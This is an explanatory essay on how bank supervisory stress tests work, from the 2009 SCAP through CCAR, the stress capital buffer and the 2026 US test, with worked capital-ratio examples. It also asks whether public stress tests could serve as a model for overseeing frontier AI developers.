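# Supervisory stress tests with public results as a model for overseeing AI developers

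## What is a supervisory stress test, and who does each part of it?

A supervisory stress test is an exercise in which a public authority estimates how each large bank would fare under hypothetical severe economic conditions, such as a deep recession. Toronto Centre's *Supervisory Stress Testing* (2024), a primer for financial supervisors, also requires that every bank face the same shock at the same time and that the supervisor use the results. The practice dates largely from the financial crisis of 2008. In early 2009 US authorities tested the country's 19 largest banks in the Supervisory Capital Assessment Program (SCAP), and supervisors in Europe, Canada and the UK later adopted the practice. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, now runs a test every year and publishes each bank's results.

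### Capital and the capital ratio

The outcome is a statement about capital, which the legal scholar Kathryn Judge, in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, defines as the equity a bank uses to fund its operations. A bank gets most of its money from depositors and other lenders, whom it must repay. The rest is equity from shareholders, to whom it owes no fixed amount. If borrowers stop repaying their loans, the bank still owes its depositors the same amount, so the loss reduces the shareholders' equity first. Once that equity is gone, the bank can no longer repay everyone.

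How much capital a bank needs depends on the size and riskiness of its business. Supervisors therefore divide its capital by its assets, after weighting each asset for risk, to get the capital ratio. Roughly, US rules count a loan to a company at its full value, an ordinary home mortgage at half and a US government bond at zero. A bank with $100bn of risk-weighted assets might hold $100bn of company loans, or $200bn of mortgages.

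Take a bank with $100bn of risk-weighted assets and $10bn of capital, which makes a ratio of 10%. In the scenario its borrowers default and it loses $6bn. It also goes on collecting interest and fees, and these bring in $3bn after costs. Leaving taxes aside, it ends with:

($10bn − $6bn + $3bn) ÷ $100bn = 7%

The US minimum, for the narrowest measure of capital (common equity tier 1), is 4.5%. The bank clears it by 2.5 percentage points.

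This calculation leaves out timing. Suppose $5bn of the losses arrive in the first year, when the bank earns only $1bn. Capital then falls to $6bn and the ratio to 6%, before better earnings in the second year bring the ratio back to 7%. Supervisors look at the lowest ratio during the recession because a bank can fail at that point even if its capital would have recovered later.

The calculation also keeps the $100bn fixed. The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025), a proposed rule that describes the full test, likewise keeps the balance sheet unchanged throughout the projection so that a bank cannot "shrink to health". Otherwise, the bank in the example could let $30bn of loans run off, divide its $7bn by $70bn, and report a ratio of 10% without adding any capital. It would also have cut its lending during a recession,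 which the test is partly meant to prevent.

The real figures for 2026 follow the same pattern. The Federal Reserve (2026) projected losses of nearly $708bn across the 32 banks tested. Their combined capital ratio fell from 12.8% to a low of 11.2%, then recovered to 12.7% by the end, and every bank stayed above its minimum throughout.

### The five parts of a test

Different people can do different parts of a stress test, and much of the argument about these tests is about who should do each part.

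| Part | What it is | Who may supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | The hypothetical bad conditions | The authority; a bank also writes its own for internal tests |
| Data | The bank's loans, securities, income and costs | The bank, usually on forms that the authority designs |
| Loss model | The equations that turn scenario and data into losses, revenue and capital | The authority, the bank, or both |
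| Pass mark | The lowest acceptable capital ratio | The authority; a bank may hold itself to a higher one |
| Consequence | What the bank must do after a poor result | The authority decides; the bank carries it out |

The Federal Reserve's *2026 Stress Test Scenarios* (2026) gives quarter-by-quarter paths for 28 variables. In the severe scenario, US unemployment rises from 4.5% to 10%, house prices fall by 30%, commercial property prices by 39% and share prices by about 58%. Eight banks with large trading businesses also face a sudden market shock. The Federal Reserve says several times that the scenarios are not forecasts. If a bank's capital ratio falls to 7% in the test, that is a projection for one hypothetical recession, and no one has estimated how likely the bank is to reach that level.

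The authority depends on the banks for data. The Federal Reserve (2026) says its models use information that banks provide, mostly through their regular regulatory reports. It can prescribe the forms and question the answers, but it has no separate record of every loan.

The authority can use the loss model to substitute its own judgement for the bank's. In the American test, this model consists of 21 component models. Some project loan losses, others project trading losses or income, and the rest combine these projections into a capital ratio over nine quarters. Many use regression, a statistical method, to estimate from past data how, for example, defaults change with unemployment. One of the Federal Reserve's written principles is that its projections should be independent of the banks' own. The Federal Reserve also concedes that relying on historical relationships can limit the models.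 This reliance seems to be both a strength and a weakness of the method, because there have been plenty of recessions to learn from but the next one may not resemble them.

A pass mark, such as a minimum of 4.5%, has no effect until someone attaches a consequence to missing it. According to Judge, a regulator that finds a bank too weak usually makes it build up capital by giving up dividends and share repurchases, the two ways a bank returns money to its shareholders. Since 2020 the Federal Reserve has also used each bank's result to set the bank's stress capital buffer, which is extra capital it must hold in ordinary times.

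### Who does the estimating

Toronto Centre calls an exercise a supervisory stress test whenever the supervisor designs and directs it, even if the banks apply their own models to their own data and submit the results. It calls that version "bottom-up", and calls the test "top-down" when the supervisor does the calculation.

Supervisory and firm-run stress tests differ enough for oversight purposes to need separate names. In a supervisory stress test in the strict sense, the authority sets the scenario and itself estimates how each bank would fare. In a firm-run test, the bank produces the estimate, even if the authority wrote the scenario. For example, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a US bank supervisor, released scenarios in February that the banks it covers must use to run their own tests (OCC, 2026). The largest banks under the Federal Reserve have a similar duty,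 in addition to undergoing the Federal Reserve's own test.

Firm-run, or bottom-up, tests have some advantages. A bank knows its own hedges and customers better than any outsider does, and Toronto Centre prefers bottom-up tests for large and complex institutions because they can draw on that knowledge. Judge adds that a bank's own test gives the supervisor separate insight into how well the bank manages risk. But the results are harder to compare across banks. If two banks report different losses on similar loans, the supervisor has to find out whether the loans differ or only the models do, and the bank whose model predicts smaller losses has no particular reason to help.

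Mixed arrangements are also common. A supervisor may let banks calculate their own losses but tell them in advance the range of loss rates it will find believable, or it may revise their figures afterwards using its own models. Supervisors did both in the 2009 test. The claim that "the authority tested the banks" can therefore cover quite different amounts of independent work, and how much weight it deserves depends partly on who supplied the loss model.

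### Scenario, models, results: three things to publish

An authority makes three separate decisions about the transparency of a stress test, and it can say yes to one and no to another. People often call a test "transparent" as though there were only one decision.

The supervisor can publish the scenario. Everyone can then see what conditions the banks faced, and a bank or an outside analyst can run the same conditions through a different model.

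The supervisor can publish the results, either as a total for the whole system or bank by bank. US law requires the Federal Reserve to publish a summary. In practice, it releases each bank's projected capital ratios, losses, revenues and expenses every June. This disclosure is meant to help investors and the public see which banks are weak.

The authority can also publish the models. The Federal Reserve was slow to do this. From 2019 it gave some information about how the models worked and listed the main variables in each. In 2025 it published the equations and coefficients and asked for comments. On 30 September 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) finalised a set of changes to make the test more transparent and the resulting capital requirements less volatile. Publishing the models mainly helps the banks, because a bank that has the scenario, the equations and its own data can compute its result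 before the authority does. It also lets outside researchers look for mistakes.

The Federal Reserve releases the final scenario before running the test, but after the date of the balance sheets it uses, so banks cannot adjust those balance sheets to suit the scenario. For 2026 it used balance sheets as they stood on 31 December 2025 and released the final scenario in February 2026. A bank that learned in February how far commercial property would fall in the scenario could no longer change the property loans it had held on 31 December. The Federal Reserve explains that a bank with earlier notice might rearrange its business to reduce its losses in the test without changing its actual risks.

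In the 2026 round this protection was weaker than the dates suggest. The Federal Reserve had already published a draft of the scenario and taken comments on it until 1 December 2025, and the final version of the severe recession generally kept the draft's story and severity. Banks therefore knew roughly what to expect at least a month before the balance-sheet date. The Federal Reserve's 2025 proposal would address this by publishing each draft by 15 October and moving the balance-sheet date back to 30 September, so that banks would see even the draft too late to act on it.

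### The companies that build frontier AI

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They run evaluations, which are structured tests, to find out what a new model can do or tends to do. An evaluation might measure whether the model can break into a computer network without human help, how much it would help a person with little training to make a biological weapon, or how often it misleads its users. When a company releases a model, it often publishes a system card, a document that reports the results of such evaluations and describes the company's precautions.

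Several developers have also adopted safety frameworks. A safety framework is a company's written policy on which abilities it would regard as dangerous, how it will look for them, and what protections it will put in place if it finds them. Under this arrangement, the developer does nearly every part of the equivalent of a bank stress test. It chooses the test conditions, produces the data, interprets the results, sets the pass mark and decides the consequences. Governments also test some models, mostly under voluntary agreements, but developers still basically run their own tests and set their own pass marks, a degree of freedom the largest US banks have not had since 2009.

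Microsoft has already considered the comparison with banks, publishing Judge's account of bank stress tests in a series on what AI testing could learn from other fields. The phrase "AI stress test" can also mean a test of how banks would cope with shocks caused by AI, which is what UK members of parliament asked for in 2026. A stress test doesn't always have to produce a capital ratio. In 2024 the European Central Bank had banks assume that a cyber attack had already succeeded, and examined how they would respond and recover. Toronto Centre describes that exercise as mostly qualitative, with supervisors discussing the findings with each bank.

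AI developers have no obvious equivalent of a bank's capital ratio, and there is no long record of AI disasters from which to estimate a loss model. But much like banks, they hold data that no one else has, and they have a commercial interest in a good result. Could a public authority design a stress test for AI developers, judge the outcome itself, and publish each company's results?

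## What did the 2009 test do, and why was it believed?

In autumn 2008 Congress gave the Treasury a $700bn rescue fund, the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP), and the Treasury used it to buy preferred shares in banks that supervisors considered viable. According to *Stress Tests and Policy* (Feldberg and Metrick, 2021), investors were still nervous in early 2009. Supervisors had checked each bank's condition at one point in time, but not how it would fare in a deeper recession.

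The stress test was one part of a much larger rescue package, the U.S. Treasury's *Financial Stability Plan* of February 2009. Treasury officials described a cycle in which uncertainty about the size of future losses kept private investors from putting capital into banks, and banks cut their lending. In *Guarantees and Capital Infusions in Response to Financial Crises C*, Ross, Rhee and Metrick (2015) write that the Treasury aimed to convince the public that banks could withstand even a very adverse economy.

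### Ten weeks of testing

The bank regulators announced the test on 25 February in a joint statement, the Federal Reserve's *Agencies to Begin Forward-Looking Economic Assessments* (2009). The test covered all 19 US bank holding companies (the parent companies of banking groups) with more than $100bn of assets. Together they held two-thirds of the assets and more than half of the loans in the US banking system. They included large lenders such as Citigroup and Wells Fargo, but also the investment bank Goldman Sachs, the insurer MetLife, and GMAC, which financed car purchases.

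The Federal Reserve later described the procedure in a white paper, *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009). Supervisors gave each firm two economic scenarios and, for each of 12 types of loan, a range of loss rates they considered plausible. In the harsher scenario, for example, the two-year range was 3–4% for prime mortgages and 21–28% for subprime mortgages, which are loans to borrowers with poor credit records. Firms could submit rates outside these ranges but needed strong evidence, especially for lower rates. In early March the firms submitted their own projections of losses and earnings for 2009 and 2010, along with detailed data about their loans.

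More than 150 examiners, economists and other specialists then reviewed these submissions. They worked in teams by type of asset, so the same people examined every firm's credit card loans. They questioned the firms for several weeks, made their own estimates from the firms' data, and adjusted the firms' figures where they thought it necessary. Senior officials decided how much capital each firm needed.

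The Federal Reserve published the white paper on 24 April, about two weeks before the results. It wanted outside analysts to be able to understand the figures, as it explained in *Board publishes white paper on process and methodologies* (2009). The results came out on 7 May. Any firm that was short of capital had until 8 June to produce a plan for raising it, and until 9 November to carry out the plan.

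### The "more adverse" scenario

Supervisors built the baseline, the milder of the two scenarios, by averaging the growth and unemployment figures from three sets of private forecasts made in February. They then wrote a "more adverse" scenario with a longer and deeper recession and used it to decide how much capital each firm needed.

| | Baseline, 2009 | Baseline, 2010 | More adverse, 2009 | More adverse, 2010 |
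|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic growth (real GDP) | −2.0% | 2.1% | −3.3% | 0.5% |
| Average unemployment | 8.4% | 8.8% | 8.9% | 10.3% |
| Change in house prices | −14% | −4% | −22% | −7% |

The five firms with more than $100bn of trading assets also had to estimate what they would lose if the market price moves of the second half of 2008 happened again all at once.

The Federal Reserve said openly that this scenario was not a worst case. Based on private forecasters' errors since the late 1970s, it put the chance of unemployment that high in 2010 at roughly 10%. The forecasters' own probabilities implied about a 15% chance that growth and unemployment would be at least as bad as in the scenario. So supervisors were testing whether the banks could get through something like the worst tenth of plausible recessions, starting from an already grim forecast.

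### Losses, pass marks and the capital gap

In a companion paper with the same title, *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009), the Federal Reserve projected that the 19 firms would lose $599bn over the two years. They and the firms they had acquired had already lost about $400bn in the 18 months to the end of 2008. The projected loss rate on loans, 9.1% over two years, was higher than any American commercial banks had suffered since 1920, including during the Depression. The supervisors expected the firms to have $363bn to absorb these losses, mostly from earnings.

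The firms had to meet two capital requirements at the end of 2010. Tier 1 capital, which includes both common and preferred shares, had to be at least 6% of risk-weighted assets. Tier 1 common capital, which excludes preferred shares, had to be at least 4%. Preferred shareholders rank ahead of common shareholders, so common equity takes the first losses. Supervisors looked only at the ratios at the end of 2010, whereas the Federal Reserve now looks at the lowest point over the test period.

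Nine firms met both capital thresholds. The other ten were short by a combined $185.0bn, based on their balance sheets at the end of 2008. Almost all of the shortfall was in common equity. Nearly all the firms had enough Tier 1 capital in total, but these ten held too much of it in other forms.

By May supervisors had cut the figure to $74.6bn to account for changes since December. Several firms had sold businesses or issued common shares, and first-quarter earnings had been better than the scenario assumed. Much of the $110.4bn reduction came from Citigroup's offer, announced on 27 February, to give common shares in exchange for preferred ones. This and its other capital actions reduced its requirement by $58.1bn. Such an exchange brings in no new money, but it leaves more capital in the form that absorbs losses first, which was what the test measured.

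| Firm | Need at end of 2008 ($bn) | Need on 7 May 2009 ($bn) |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of America | 46.5 | 33.9 |
| Wells Fargo | 17.3 | 13.7 |
| GMAC | 6.7 | 11.5 |
| Citigroup | 92.6 | 5.5 |
| Regions | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| SunTrust | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| KeyCorp | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| Morgan Stanley | 8.3 | 1.8 |
| Fifth Third | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| PNC | 2.3 | 0.6 |

### One bank through the table: Bank of America

Each of the 19 firms got its own page of results. Bank of America's, set beside the total for all the firms, looked like this:

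| Source of loss | All 19 firms ($bn) | Share of loans lost | Bank of America ($bn) | Share of loans lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First mortgages | 102.3 | 8.8% | 22.1 | 6.8% |
| Second mortgages and home-equity loans | 83.2 | 13.8% | 21.4 | 13.5% |
| Loans to companies | 60.1 | 6.1% | 15.7 | 7.0% |
| Commercial property loans | 53.0 | 8.5% | 9.4 | 9.1% |
| Credit cards | 82.4 | 22.5% | 19.1 | 23.5% |
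| Securities | 35.2 | – | 8.5 | – |
| Trading and counterparties | 99.3 | – | 24.1 | – |
| Other | 83.7 | – | 16.4 | – |
| Total | 599.2 | – | 136.6 | – |

Of the $136.6bn, $13.3bn had already shown up as discounts on loans that the bank acquired in mergers. Supervisors expected it to have another $74.5bn from earnings, after additions to its reserves. That leaves a hole in its capital of:

$136.6bn − $13.3bn − $74.5bn = $48.8bn

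The bank started with $173.2bn of Tier 1 capital and $1,633.8bn of risk-weighted assets. Leaving aside taxes and preferred dividends, the $48.8bn hole reduces its Tier 1 ratio from 10.6% to about 7.6%, comfortably above the 6% pass mark. But only $74.5bn of its capital was common equity (by coincidence, the same figure as the earnings). Subtracting the hole leaves $25.7bn, or about 1.6% of risk-weighted assets, so the bank would need roughly another $40bn to reach the 4% pass mark for common equity.

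The published need was higher, at $46.5bn. Supervisors also allowed for taxes, preferred dividends and assets the bank might have to bring back onto its balance sheet, but the page of results does not itemise these steps. They then subtracted $12.7bn for the bank's first-quarter results and capital actions, which left $33.9bn after rounding, the largest requirement of any firm. An outsider could therefore follow most of the calculation and see that the problem was the make-up of the bank's capital more than the amount.

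### Raising the money

In November the Federal Reserve (2009) announced that nine of the ten firms had met their requirement. The ten had issued $39bn of new common equity and other eligible securities, converted $23bn of preferred shares into common stock, and gained $9bn by selling businesses and assets. Some had also cut dividends or earned more than expected. Their common equity had risen by more than $77bn in total, slightly more than the $74.6bn supervisors had asked for.

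GMAC was the exception. Its requirement had grown since the end of 2008 while every other firm's had shrunk, and supervisors expected it to have no earnings left over to put towards its losses in the scenario. Of the $11.5bn it needed, $9.1bn had to be new Tier 1 capital, so it couldn't meet the requirement just by swapping one kind of share for another, as Citigroup had done. In November it was discussing terms with the Treasury for an investment from the part of TARP set aside for the car industry.

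### Why investors might have believed the results

Feldberg and Metrick report a widely held view that the test reassured markets much more than the earlier capital injections did, because it gave a credible estimate of how much capital the largest banks might need. They do not measure the effect. Feldberg (2024), in *Stress Testing*, told a congressional subcommittee that publishing the results had calmed the worst fears in the market. He covered several of the tested banks as a Federal Reserve analyst in 2009, so he knows the episode well but is judging his own institution's work.

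One explanation is the amount of detail published. Supervisors normally keep what they learn about a bank confidential, and the Federal Reserve said it was deliberately departing from that practice to reduce uncertainty. An investor who was most worried about credit cards could look up each firm's projected card losses and judge whether they were high enough. Projected loss rates also varied widely between firms, from 3.4% to nearly 12% for first mortgages, which suggests that supervisors had looked at the loans rather than applying one rate to every firm. Still, detailed figures can be wrong, and readers had no access to the underlying loan data.

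The common scenario made the figures comparable. If every bank had chosen its own recession, a low loss might only have reflected a mild scenario. *Credibility and Crisis Stress Testing* lists conditions for a believable crisis test, including severity, comparable and simultaneous assessments, and testers whom the public regards as independent and competent. The 2009 test does well on comparability but less well on independence, because the government held $216bn of preferred shares in the 19 firms and had a strong interest in a reassuring result.

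This makes the supervisors' scrutiny of the banks' own estimates more important, and there is some evidence that the scrutiny was real. Supervisors built their own models for commercial property loans and compared the results with the banks' figures. They also examined more than 100,000 individual securities for possible losses. On 9 April, during the exercise, the body that sets US accounting standards issued new guidance on when a firm must recognise losses on its securities. The supervisors declined to apply it in the more adverse scenario, because they wanted to allow for banks having to sell the securities before prices recovered.

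It is harder to tell how far the scrutiny changed the results. The Federal Reserve reported that its final figures for credit cards were generally close to the firms' own. But the published tables contain only the supervisors' final estimates, not the banks' original submissions, so readers could not see which banks had been optimistic or by how much. They also could not see how much the banks' bargaining before 7 May had changed the figures.

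### The Treasury's money, and Judge's argument

All of this explains why the numbers might have deserved belief, but not why supervisors were willing to produce and publish such bad ones. Judge emphasizes the second question. In her account, supervisors could risk a rigorous and realistic test because the Treasury already had the $700bn. If the test exposed a bank that could not raise enough capital from investors, the Treasury could supply the rest.

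Without a public backstop, a supervisor might find that a large bank needs $30bn that no private investor will provide. If the supervisor publishes the finding, the bank's lenders have good reason to withdraw their money, and the bank may fail sooner. A supervisor who expects this has a motive to pick a mild scenario or say nothing. Investors know this, so they have little reason to trust a good result. Judge concludes that regulators hesitate to run any public exercise that might reveal bad news unless they have the means to contain the consequences.

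Documents from the time fit this account. The U.S. Treasury's *The Capital Assistance Program and Its Role in the Financial Stability Plan* describes the test and the money as two parts of one programme. A bank that needed capital had six months to look for private investors. It could secure the Treasury's commitment at the start of that period and draw the money only at the end. The Treasury also had enough money to make this commitment believable. By February 2009 it had deployed the first $350bn of its fund. The remaining half was also needed for other purposes, but it was nearly twice the initial gap of $185bn. On the day of the results, Federal Reserve chairman Bernanke (2009), in *Statement regarding the Supervisory Capital Assessment Program*, promised that the Treasury stood ready to provide "whatever additional capital may be necessary".

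The Treasury deliberately set unattractive terms so that banks would look for money elsewhere first. The U.S. Treasury said it would receive preferred shares paying a 9% dividend, which could convert into common shares at 10% below their price before 9 February. It also planned to cap a participating bank's ordinary dividend at one cent a quarter and restrict its buybacks, cash takeovers and executive pay. No bank applied, and the programme closed in November 2009. The commitment may still have been necessary, because it could make a bad result survivable without any bank drawing on it. GMAC did need public money, but got it through a different programme.

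Judge's *Stress Testing During Times of War* (2020) extends the argument to crises in general, holding that stress tests matter more in a crisis than in calm times, provided the scenario reflects the economy's actual troubles. In a summary for the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Stress Testing During a Pandemic* (2020), she observes that the authorities had far less discretion during the Covid crisis than the Treasury had in 2009. She suggests, among other things, creating special powers in advance that regulators could use only during systemic distress and for a limited time.

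A less flattering reading of the same facts is that the test was a dignified way to announce a guarantee, and the 150 specialists were mostly there for appearance. If the government was going to stand behind all 19 firms, a lender to one of them hardly needed to believe the loss estimates, as long as it believed Bernanke.

Public money alone was evidently not enough, since the rescue fund had existed since the autumn and the Treasury had already put money into these firms without calming investors. Shareholders were also less protected than lenders, because government capital could keep a bank open and still leave its existing shareholders owning a much smaller part of it. Anyone buying new shares therefore had a reason to care whether $33.9bn was really enough for Bank of America. The ten firms issued $39bn of new securities, although the Federal Reserve's announcement gives no breakdown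 of the buyers. It seems most plausible that the test and the money depended on each other, with the test putting a limit on how much capital the banks might need and the fund making it safe to publish the figure.

### What else was going on

The scenario soon looked less severe. By the time the white paper appeared in April, private forecasters had raised their average prediction for unemployment in 2010 from 8.8% to 9.3%, closing a third of the gap between the expected outcome and the one meant to be severe. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, unemployment averaged 9.3% in 2009, above the 8.9% in the "more adverse" scenario, and 9.6% in 2010, below the scenario's 10.3%. Over the two years together, the real labour market was almost as bad as the one in the test.

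This counts against the scenario as a measure of severe stress, but less against the capital requirements based on it. Supervisors expected a large share of the losses to depend on house prices, which fell far less in 2009 than the 22% they had assumed. They had also combined the scenario with loan losses higher than those of the 1930s. A sceptic in May 2009 could think the unemployment path too mild and still find the loss estimates harsh enough. The Federal Reserve made roughly this case when it said its estimates were near the middle of those other analysts had recently published, though it admitted that many of these were not directly comparable because they covered different periods or assumed different economic conditions.

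It is harder to tell how much, if any, of the recovery in confidence was due to the test. The same plan of February 2009 included a fund to buy troubled assets from banks, which was to start at up to $500bn, and up to $1 trillion of support for consumer and business lending. The Treasury and the Federal Reserve were also committed to spending up to $600bn to bring down mortgage rates, and the government had a separate economic stimulus under way. The banks' first-quarter earnings were better than the scenario assumed, and the new accounting guidance arrived in April. Any of these could have made investors more willing to hold bank shares that spring. Economists have tried to isolate the test's effect by studying share prices around the announcements, but supervisors tested all 19 of the largest firms at the same time, which left no similar untested banks for comparison.

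## How did a crisis measure become an annual rule?

When the Federal Reserve published the 2009 stress test results, it said it did not intend the extra capital as a new standard. Congress made stress tests permanent the next year. Daniel Tarullo, the Federal Reserve governor in charge of bank supervision from 2009 to 2017, thinks the success of the 2009 test helped persuade legislators (*Reconsidering the Regulatory Uses of Stress Testing*, 2024). He helped build the regime that his paper criticises.

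The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress's main response to the crisis, required the Federal Reserve to test large banks every year under at least three scenarios and publish a summary of the results. It also required banks to run their own tests. The Act did not say what should happen to a bank whose results showed too little capital. The Federal Reserve decided that itself in a late 2011 rule that tied banks' payments to shareholders to the tests.

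### The annual capital plan review

The Federal Reserve first ran its new procedure, the Comprehensive Capital Analysis and Review (CCAR), in 2011. Each bank submitted a capital plan listing the dividends and share repurchases it wanted to make. The Federal Reserve projected the bank's capital through a severe recession, assuming the bank made all of these payouts. If any required ratio fell below its minimum in any of the nine quarters, the Federal Reserve would normally object to the plan, and the bank had to submit a new one with smaller payouts.

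The bank in the earlier example has $100bn of risk-weighted assets, and its capital ratio falls from 10% to a low of 6%. If it also planned to pay shareholders $2bn before reaching that low, its ratio would fall to 4%, below the 5% pass mark that the Federal Reserve used in the early reviews. To pass, it would have to cut the planned payout by $1bn.

This remedy was much milder than the one in 2009, when banks had to find new capital within six months and the Treasury was ready to supply it if they couldn't. A bank that failed a CCAR test had not yet suffered the projected losses, and if it was profitable it could build up capital by keeping money it had planned to pay out to shareholders. So in calm times the Federal Reserve could announce that a bank had failed without having a rescue fund, at least as long as the shortfall was small compared with the bank's profits.

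Supervisors also took over more of the estimating. In 2009 they had corrected the banks' own projections, but for CCAR they built their own loss model, which they did not disclose. They had to invent more of the scenario as well. By early 2009 most of the market shock had already happened, so they only had to judge how much worse things could get. In later years they wrote a hypothetical recession and added "salient risks", such as a bad outcome to Europe's government debt problems, because the next crisis would probably have a different cause.

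A bank could fail the test even if all its ratios were high enough. The Federal Reserve could make a qualitative objection if it did not trust the way the bank had arrived at its plan. Tarullo traces this power to the discovery, during the 2009 test, that many of the largest banks needed days to work out how much they stood to lose if one important trading partner failed. A bank with records that poor might do well in the official scenario and still be badly exposed to another.

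### Citigroup in 2014

The Federal Reserve (2014) reviewed 30 banks, 12 for the first time, and objected to five capital plans, four on qualitative grounds. Its report, *Comprehensive Capital Analysis and Review 2014*, gives each bank's lowest projected capital ratio in the severe scenario, assuming the bank made the payouts it had requested, and the pass mark for that ratio was 5%.

| Bank | Lowest projected ratio | Decision |
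|---|---|---|
| Zions | 4.4% | Objection, on the numbers |
| Bank of America | 5.0% (5.3% after cutting its plan) | No objection |
| JPMorgan Chase | 5.5% | No objection |
| Morgan Stanley | 5.9% | No objection |
| Wells Fargo | 6.1% | No objection |
| Citigroup | 6.5% | Objection, qualitative |
| HSBC's US unit | 6.6% | Objection, qualitative |
| Santander's US unit | 7.9% | Objection, qualitative |
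| RBS Citizens | 9.0% | Objection, qualitative |

Bank of America's first plan met the required ratio in this table but missed two others. The Federal Reserve showed every bank its preliminary estimates and let it reduce its planned payouts before the final decision. Bank of America and Goldman Sachs did this and passed, while Zions made no change and failed.

Citigroup had asked to buy back $6.4bn of its shares by early 2015 and raise its quarterly dividend from one cent a share to five, according to BuzzFeed News' *Federal Reserve Rejects Citi's Buyback And Dividend Plans* (2014). Its buyback programme the year before was $1.2bn. On the numbers, Citigroup could afford the increase better than JPMorgan could its own plan.

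The Federal Reserve objected because it doubted Citigroup's ability to project revenue and losses for important parts of its business outside the United States. It also found that Citigroup's internal stress scenarios did not cover all its activities. Supervisors had raised some of these problems before, and Citigroup had not fixed them well enough. No single problem would have justified an objection, but together they made the whole planning process look unreliable.

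Citigroup could keep its existing dividend and buybacks but could not increase them. Its shares fell more than 5% in after-hours trading. It originally had until 26 June to submit a new plan, but the four banks that failed on qualitative grounds asked for more time, and the Federal Reserve gave them until January 2015.

An outsider can check Zions's failure by comparing 4.4% with 5%. The public explanation of Citigroup's failure is a single paragraph with no score or stated threshold, so outsiders can't check it the same way, and another team of examiners might have passed the bank. But a standard scenario could easily miss the weakness that the examiners described. Tarullo reports that the threat of an objection made senior managers finally deal with problems supervisors had complained about for years, such as poor modelling of the extreme events that could hurt their bank in particular.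 He is again judging his own policy, but his account is plausible, because a blocked dividend gets a chief executive's attention and a confidential letter may not.

### Fewer banks, fewer scenarios, no qualitative objection

In 2018 Congress generally raised the asset threshold for the stricter post-crisis bank rules from $50bn to $250bn. Banks with between $100bn and $250bn, a group that later included Silicon Valley Bank, still had to take "periodic" tests, which the Federal Reserve interpreted as every two years. Congress also reduced the minimum number of scenarios from three to two. One is a baseline, so a single recession determines each bank's result.

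The Federal Reserve announced in March 2019 that it would limit the qualitative objection, which it later dropped. In March 2020 it replaced the yearly decision on each capital plan with a formula. Lael Brainard, a governor who had supported the idea early on, voted against the final version, which Tarullo describes as considerably friendlier to banks than the outline he presented in 2016.

### The stress capital buffer

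All banks already had to hold a fixed buffer of 2.5% of risk-weighted assets above the 4.5% minimum. For large banks, the Federal Reserve replaced this with the stress capital buffer:

Buffer = largest projected fall in the capital ratio + (four quarters of planned dividends ÷ risk-weighted assets)

If the sum is below 2.5%, the buffer is 2.5%.

The example bank's ratio falls by 4 percentage points, from 10% to 6%. If it plans to pay $0.4bn of dividends over four quarters, its buffer is:

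4.0% + ($0.4bn ÷ $100bn) = 4.4%

Its total requirement is therefore 4.5% + 4.4% = 8.9%, or $8.9bn of capital. If the bank starts the recession with exactly this amount, pays its dividends and loses capital as projected, it will have $4.5bn left at the worst point, which is the minimum. If its ratio had fallen by 1.5 points instead, its buffer would have come to 1.9%, and the floor would have raised it to 2.5%.

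A bank that drops into its buffer faces limits on dividends and buybacks rather than a failing grade, and the limits tighten as its ratio falls. The example bank has $10bn, so it could pay out $1.1bn before the limits applied.

For a real case, the Federal Reserve's *Large Bank Capital Requirements* (2026) gives Citigroup a buffer of 3.6%. Citigroup also has a surcharge of 3.5%, which the Federal Reserve imposes because the bank's failure would damage the global financial system. Its requirement is:

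4.5% + 3.6% + 3.5% = 11.6%

Citigroup's buffer is above the floor, so its projected fall and four quarters of dividends must have totaled about 3.6% of its risk-weighted assets.

The formula requires banks to hold less capital against planned payouts than the old review did. Suppose the example bank also wanted to buy back $1bn of shares a year. Under CCAR, it would have had to show that it could survive the recession while paying for two years of dividends and buybacks, about $2.8bn in total. The new buffer counts only one year of dividends, or $0.4bn. The surcharge partly offsets this for the eight most systemically important US banks. Regional banks have no surcharge, and Tarullo concludes that the change lowered their total requirements.

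Feldberg and Metrick supported the buffer while it was still a proposal because it combined a fixed minimum with a part that responds to risk. They also argued that supervisors should not force banks to adjust too quickly in calm times. Investors treat a skipped dividend as a warning, so forcing a bank to skip one over a hypothetical loss could harm stability more than help it.

### The 2026 test

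The Federal Reserve (2026) projected $708bn of losses in the 2026 test, including roughly $200bn from credit cards, $160bn from loans to companies and $75bn from commercial property. All 32 banks passed, and their combined capital ratio fell by 1.6 percentage points.

This was a smaller fall than in other recent years, even though projected loan losses rose. Banks had been earning more interest, and in the Federal Reserve's models a bank with strong recent interest income also earns more in a recession. The 2026 scenario also left banks with more interest income because the yield on ten-year government bonds fell by only 1.8 percentage points, compared with 3.3 points in the 2025 scenario. American Banker's *Banks ace stress test but no capital changes at stake* (2026) puts the total effect of higher interest income at half a percentage point of capital. Some other parts of the 2026 scenario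 were harsher. For example, commercial property prices fell by 39% instead of 30%, and share prices by 58% instead of 50%.

None of this changed how much capital any bank had to hold. In February the Federal Reserve (2026) had voted to keep the existing buffers until 2027, when it could calculate new ones with models that took account of public comments. Michelle Bowman, its vice chair for supervision, said the delay would let it correct any deficiencies in the models first. As a result, eight of the banks will keep their buffers from the 2024 test, because they did not take part in 2025.

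### What the annual tests changed

Tarullo cites a Federal Reserve estimate that the common equity ratio of the banks in CCAR rose from 4.9% in early 2009 to 12.3% at the end of 2018. Feldberg and Metrick say the tests contributed to this increase, as one would expect, because the Federal Reserve was using them to limit payouts in those years. But regulators were also raising the ordinary capital requirements, and Tarullo points out that regulators could have reached the same level with higher fixed requirements and no stress test at all. In his view, the case for the tests is that they require extra capital from the banks whose particular assets would do worst, so the system can be equally safe with less capital overall.

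*Lending Implications of U.S. Bank Stress Tests* (Acharya, Berger and Roman, 2018) compared tested banks with other banks and found that the tested ones reduced their lending, especially to riskier borrowers. *Stress Tests and Small Business Lending* (Cortés and co-authors, 2020) similarly found that the banks most affected by the tests moved their small business lending towards safer local markets and charged higher interest on small loans. Total lending to small firms did not fall, and smaller banks gained market share in places that had depended on the tested banks.

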